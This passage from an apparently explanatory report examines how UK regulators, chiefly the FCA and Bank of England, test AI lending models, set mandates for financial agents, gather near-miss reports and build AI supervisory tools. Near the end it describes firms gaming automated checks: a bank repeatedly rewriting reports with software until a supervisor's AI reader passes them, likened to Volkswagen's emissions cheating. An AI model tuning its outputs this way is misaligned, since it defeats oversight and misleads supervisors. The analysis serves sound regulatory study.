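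Other tests come closer to measuring whether the decisions were right. One, usually credited to the economist Gary Becker, compares default rates among borrowers from two groups who were only just approved. If the lender holds both groups to the same standard, these borrowers should default equally often. If 2% default in group A and 5% in group B, the lender has apparently held group A to a stricter standard. With 500 such borrowers in each group, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. However, the lender has to wait a year or more for the defaults, and the test covers only people who got a loan.

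A lender can get some of the missing information by approving a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends £8,000 each to 500 such applicants with an average estimated default risk of 8%, and loses 60% of the money when someone defaults. It should expect about 40 defaults and £192,000 in losses, before counting the interest it earns. If only 15 people default, the model's estimates have been too high. The experiment also harms some borrowers, who will end up with debts they can't pay.

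None of these tests would have found the false phone bill behind the £8,000 refusal. Because software is easy to rerun, the bank could recalculate every refusal with each adverse record removed in turn, and refer a case to an underwriter if removing any one record would reverse the decision. The applicant's estimate fell from 7.2% to 4.1% without the phone bill, so the bank would have referred her application. If the bank refuses 2,500 people a month and one refusal in ten depends on a single record, underwriters would have 250 extra cases a month, which would take about 33 hours at eight minutes each. They could ask each applicant whether the record was correct, though most records would turn out to be.

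### Why firms want supervisors to judge results

Firms would like more weight placed on testing and monitoring results. The Bank of England held roundtables in late 2025 with challenger banks and larger banks focused on Britain, with global banks, and with insurers. Several participants thought validation based on a model's inner workings "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex models. They expected the difficulty to grow as generative AI and agents spread, and said agents also cast doubt on the idea of a human in the loop.

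Several participants at the firms held this view, but the Bank of England did not adopt it. The firms also have an interest in the answer, because dropping the hardest part of validation would speed up their adoption of AI. Their risk staff were approaching AI cautiously, partly because they lacked expertise and partly because they wanted to be able to prove they had met supervisors' expectations. Participants disagreed about whether this was too cautious.

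In the letter to the Treasury Committee, Breeden cited the roundtables as evidence that the industry had welcomed the PRA's flexible, outcomes-focused approach. The industry did welcome it, but that is weak evidence of whether the approach protects customers.

The participants have a point about large language models, though a bank that can do the same job with an interpretable model doesn't have this problem. In other cases, supervisors would give up part of a check that firms widely carry out before launch and rely on ongoing monitoring, which many British firms don't report.

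The FCA already leans towards outcome testing. Lewis Silkin reports that one of the FCA's concerns is firms that explain how a model works without demonstrating good results. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the firms that the FCA praised tested results for customers with different characteristics and kept monitoring those results after launch.

The FCA's *Mills Review* expects outcome testing to get harder as people delegate more to AI. It finds that the Consumer Duty works well when a person makes the decision. Once AI prepares or takes the actions, it may make thousands of small choices over time, and a customer may lose money before noticing a problem. An agent that moves someone's savings every week has no single outcome to test. The bank could compare the customer's total return with what an ordinary savings account would have paid, but it would need to agree on that benchmark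 before the agent started.

### Records, limits and near-misses

A good record of the decision helps a refused customer more than good average outcomes across all customers. The record should include everything Earnest must now record about an application, as well as the model version and any change a person made. According to National Law Review, the FCA found that some firms in Britain had no structured approach to testing and governance, which led to gaps in documentation and auditability. These weaknesses are similar to those at bunq and Earnest.

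Storage costs little, since a million decisions a year at 50 kilobytes each take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. It costs more to protect all that personal data and keep old models in working order. A bank that rents its model from a supplier may be unable to run it again, even if the bank saved every input and can show what came out.

Firms also need to keep logs long enough for an investigator to use them. The EU's AI Act will require firms that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The decisions in the bunq and Earnest cases were all much more than six months old when the authorities reached a conclusion. The four-year period in Earnest's settlement seems closer to what an investigator needs.

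Limits on an agent prevent some decisions instead of explaining them afterwards. The *Mills Review* recommends minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including a verifiable link to the user and a mandate stating what the agent may do, up to what limit, and how the user can revoke the mandate. For example, a customer might allow an agent to move up to £5,000 into savings accounts at authorised banks until 31 March. A bank that received the agent's instruction could check it against the mandate, and refuse it if it exceeded the mandate, without knowing anything about the model.

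A bank can't tell from a mandate whether an instruction within its limits is a good idea. The agent could move the £5,000 from an account paying 4% to one paying 3% without breaching those limits. Even with a mandate, the customer would need a way to complain and the bank would need a kill switch.

Mandates also require banks, payment companies and agent developers to agree on a common format. The *Mills Review* favours building the standards through Open Finance, the FCA's planned system for sharing customers' financial data. That approach could cover many kinds of product, but the *Review* acknowledges that agents may spread before the standards exist.

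Near-miss reporting would give supervisors information about failures that almost did harm. The FCA announced its plan to require such reporting in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), a speech by its chief data, information and intelligence officer. Legal 500 quotes Rusu as saying that "near-miss reporting for agentic AI is becoming a national security priority" as well as a regulatory one.

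Suppose 50 firms use the same agent software, and each once catches the software about to pay a fraudulent invoice. Each firm would probably treat this as an isolated incident. A supervisor with all 50 reports could see that criminals had found a weakness, and warn the firms before one of them failed to stop a fraudulent payment.

Aviation has the longest experience with confidential incident reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes names before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. In finance, by contrast, the authority that receives the report may later fine the firm. Bunq raised the same problem with DNB. A firm that expects a fine has good reason to decide that an incident was too small to report.

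Near-miss reporting also requires a definition of a near-miss. At the lender with 10,000 recommendations a day, reviewers who catch half of the 100 wrong ones prevent 50 errors daily. Reporting every one would overwhelm the supervisor with reports from a single firm, but if firms report only dramatic failures, the supervisor will miss those that develop slowly. A sensible rule might require individual reports about agents that exceeded their permissions and monthly totals for ordinary corrections, though neither would include errors that nobody caught.

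### Testing with the supervisor in the room

AI Live Testing, part of the FCA's AI Lab, lets firms try out systems in real conditions with support from the regulator's staff. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each, and began work with the first in October 2025. Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (2026) lists NatWest, Monzo and Santander in that first group, which looked at uses such as helping customers resolve debts. The second group started in April 2026 and is testing uses including payments by agents, credit score insights and money-laundering detection.

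FCA staff can learn things here that they couldn't learn from documents. They can watch how a system works with real customers and ask the developers about a strange result the same week. The *Mills Review* calls for the FCA to go further and build its own capability to assess models, so that it doesn't have to rely solely on what firms and suppliers report.

But the scheme is tiny compared with the tens of thousands of firms the FCA regulates, and its participants applied to join. A lender with a neglected credit model from 2019 is unlikely to volunteer it. Suppliers also continue to release updates after testing ends. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so nobody outside the scheme can yet tell how many problems it caught.

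The FCA (2026) reports that applications to two of its older innovation services, the Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, rose by 49% in a year. Most participants at the Bank of England's roundtables saw no need for the Bank or the PRA to set up another sandbox.

### The Agentic Supervisory Model

Human examiners can't watch every firm, so the FCA's *Mills Review* recommends giving them AI tools in what it calls an Agentic Supervisory Model. The software would sort firms' submissions, compare the evidence with the FCA's expectations, draft requests for information and track unresolved problems. In time, firms' AI agents might send data directly to the FCA's.

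The larger ambition is for the FCA to monitor complaints, prices and customers' results at many firms in close to real time. It could then notice a slight rise in refusals at every lender that used the same supplier. In a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), the FCA's chief executive similarly called for more attention to risks across the whole system.

The *Mills Review* would have the FCA's staff decide what to do about a firm. On its scale of human roles, staff could become approvers, who authorise what AI has prepared, but should not become observers. It once describes the goal as "AI as Approver", which would reverse the roles, but the rest of the text makes it clear enough that staff would do the approving. Even then, a supervisor who approves 60 draft requests in a morning may have no more real authority than an underwriter with 25 seconds per loan.

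The FCA is already building tools to help it supervise firms. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes software to help oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms that will come under the FCA's money-laundering supervision in 2028. The FCA will use another tool, a "market first responder" agent, to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report their transactions. It receives about a billion rows of market data a day, so it could hardly do this work by hand. According to The Paypers (2026), the FCA has also released its rulebook in a form that software can read, and is working on a similar system for collecting data from firms.

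These tools use AI to supervise firms, which is different from supervising the AI that firms use. The market agent may work well because trading firms already report individual transactions. Monitoring loan refusals would require lenders to report individual applications, including those they refused. American mortgage lenders have done this for decades under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, so it is feasible. British lenders would have to pay for a new reporting system, and applicants would have to accept that a public authority would hold records of their rejected applications.

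### How many authorities have such tools?

Few authorities are close to what the *Mills Review* imagines. The *State of SupTech Report 2025* surveyed 148 supervisors about supervisory technology, or suptech. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues report in an article for S&P Global how far those authorities had got with generative AI.

| Stage of generative AI use | Share of authorities |
|---|---|
| Not yet applicable to their work | 36% |
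| Initial exploration | 30% |
| Pilot | 16% |
| Limited deployment | 16% |
| Sustained deployment | 2% |

According to the article, 30% of financial institutions also claimed to have fully deployed generative AI, while 54% of the supervisors said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools. Only about 18% of supervisors and central banks had a clear AI strategy, and having a strategy does not mean having a rule about when staff may rely on a tool. Digital Transformation Solutions, which co-wrote the article and co-published the survey, runs a platform for this kind of technology, so it has a commercial interest in the gap.

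The results of a smaller survey are more encouraging. In Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), about three-quarters of 35 institutions used AI in supervision, compared with 24% a year earlier. However, the two surveys measure different things. Central Banking's survey would count an authority that uses AI to summarise documents as a user, and summarising was the most common use. The institutions surveyed may also have differed between the two years.

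Financial authorities in poorer countries are further behind in adopting suptech. According to Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026), 53% of authorities in emerging and developing economies used some kind of suptech, compared with 85% in advanced economies.

The tools can save time. Fernández and colleagues describe software at Italy's securities regulator that checks bond documents for misleading environmental claims and has cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes. A central bank they interviewed uses an agent to review risks at the firms it supervises in less than a day instead of a week. The article doesn't give error rates for either tool, so it is hard to tell how much the supervisors miss.

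Many authorities also lack data on the industry's use of AI. In the 2026 Cambridge survey, 24% of authorities collected it and another 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. Without that data, an authority can't trace a problem to a shared model, however good its software is.

### When the supervisor's tool is wrong

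In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2022), Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann expected AI to help the authorities as well as banks, but thought its users would have to trust systems that they could not fully understand and that others could learn to exploit.

False alarms alone could cause a lot of trouble. Suppose 90 of the 9,000 small trading firms have a serious problem, and a tool flags 90% of them but also 5% of the sound firms. It would correctly flag 81 firms and wrongly flag about 446, so only about 15% of the flagged firms would have a problem. The tool would still be useful, because examiners could look at 527 firms instead of 9,000. But a supervisor who treated a flag as proof would usually be wrong, and a firm that asked why it was under suspicion might not get an adequate explanation.

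DNB found a reasonable way round this. It used software only to help choose which bunq files to read, and it based the fine on the files themselves, so bunq could dispute each finding without disputing the software. The *Mills Review* would hold the FCA's AI to the standards of explanation, audit and human oversight that the FCA expects of firms. A firm under investigation might reasonably ask for the evidence as well.

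Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. Suppose a bank's checks miss a share *p* of errors and the supervisor's tool misses the same share. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If the firm's check and the supervisor's tool each miss 10% of errors and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 5.5%. If both rely on the same language model and miss exactly the same cases, it is 10%, and the supervisor's tool adds nothing. Because a few providers supply so many firms, a supervisor that buys a leading model may well choose one that many of its banks use. It could instead choose a different model or a simple statistical test, even if that performed slightly worse on its own.

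Firms may also learn to satisfy the test without improving the result. In 2015, American authorities exposed Volkswagen for programming diesel cars to run more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. If the FCA used software to read firms' reports and a misleading draft had a 10% chance of getting past it, a bank with a similar tool could test 20 drafts privately. If the drafts passed or failed independently, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This could happen without anyone at the bank intending it, if staff told the software to keep rewriting the report until it raised no concerns.

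Supervisors can make this harder by changing their tests without notice and by checking some firms at random. But they can't keep everything secret, because firms need to know what the rules require.

A supervisor's AI would also work mostly from the banks' own data. In the £8,000 case, the bank's file and the credit bureau's both list the phone bill as missed, so a more powerful tool would find the same false record in two places. Only the applicant could say that she had paid it. An examiner could phone 300 refused applicants, go through the main reasons for each refusal and ask whether the facts were right. If 1% of refusals were based on a false record and everyone answered, the examiner would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one applicant affected. At half an hour each, the calls would take one person about four weeks.
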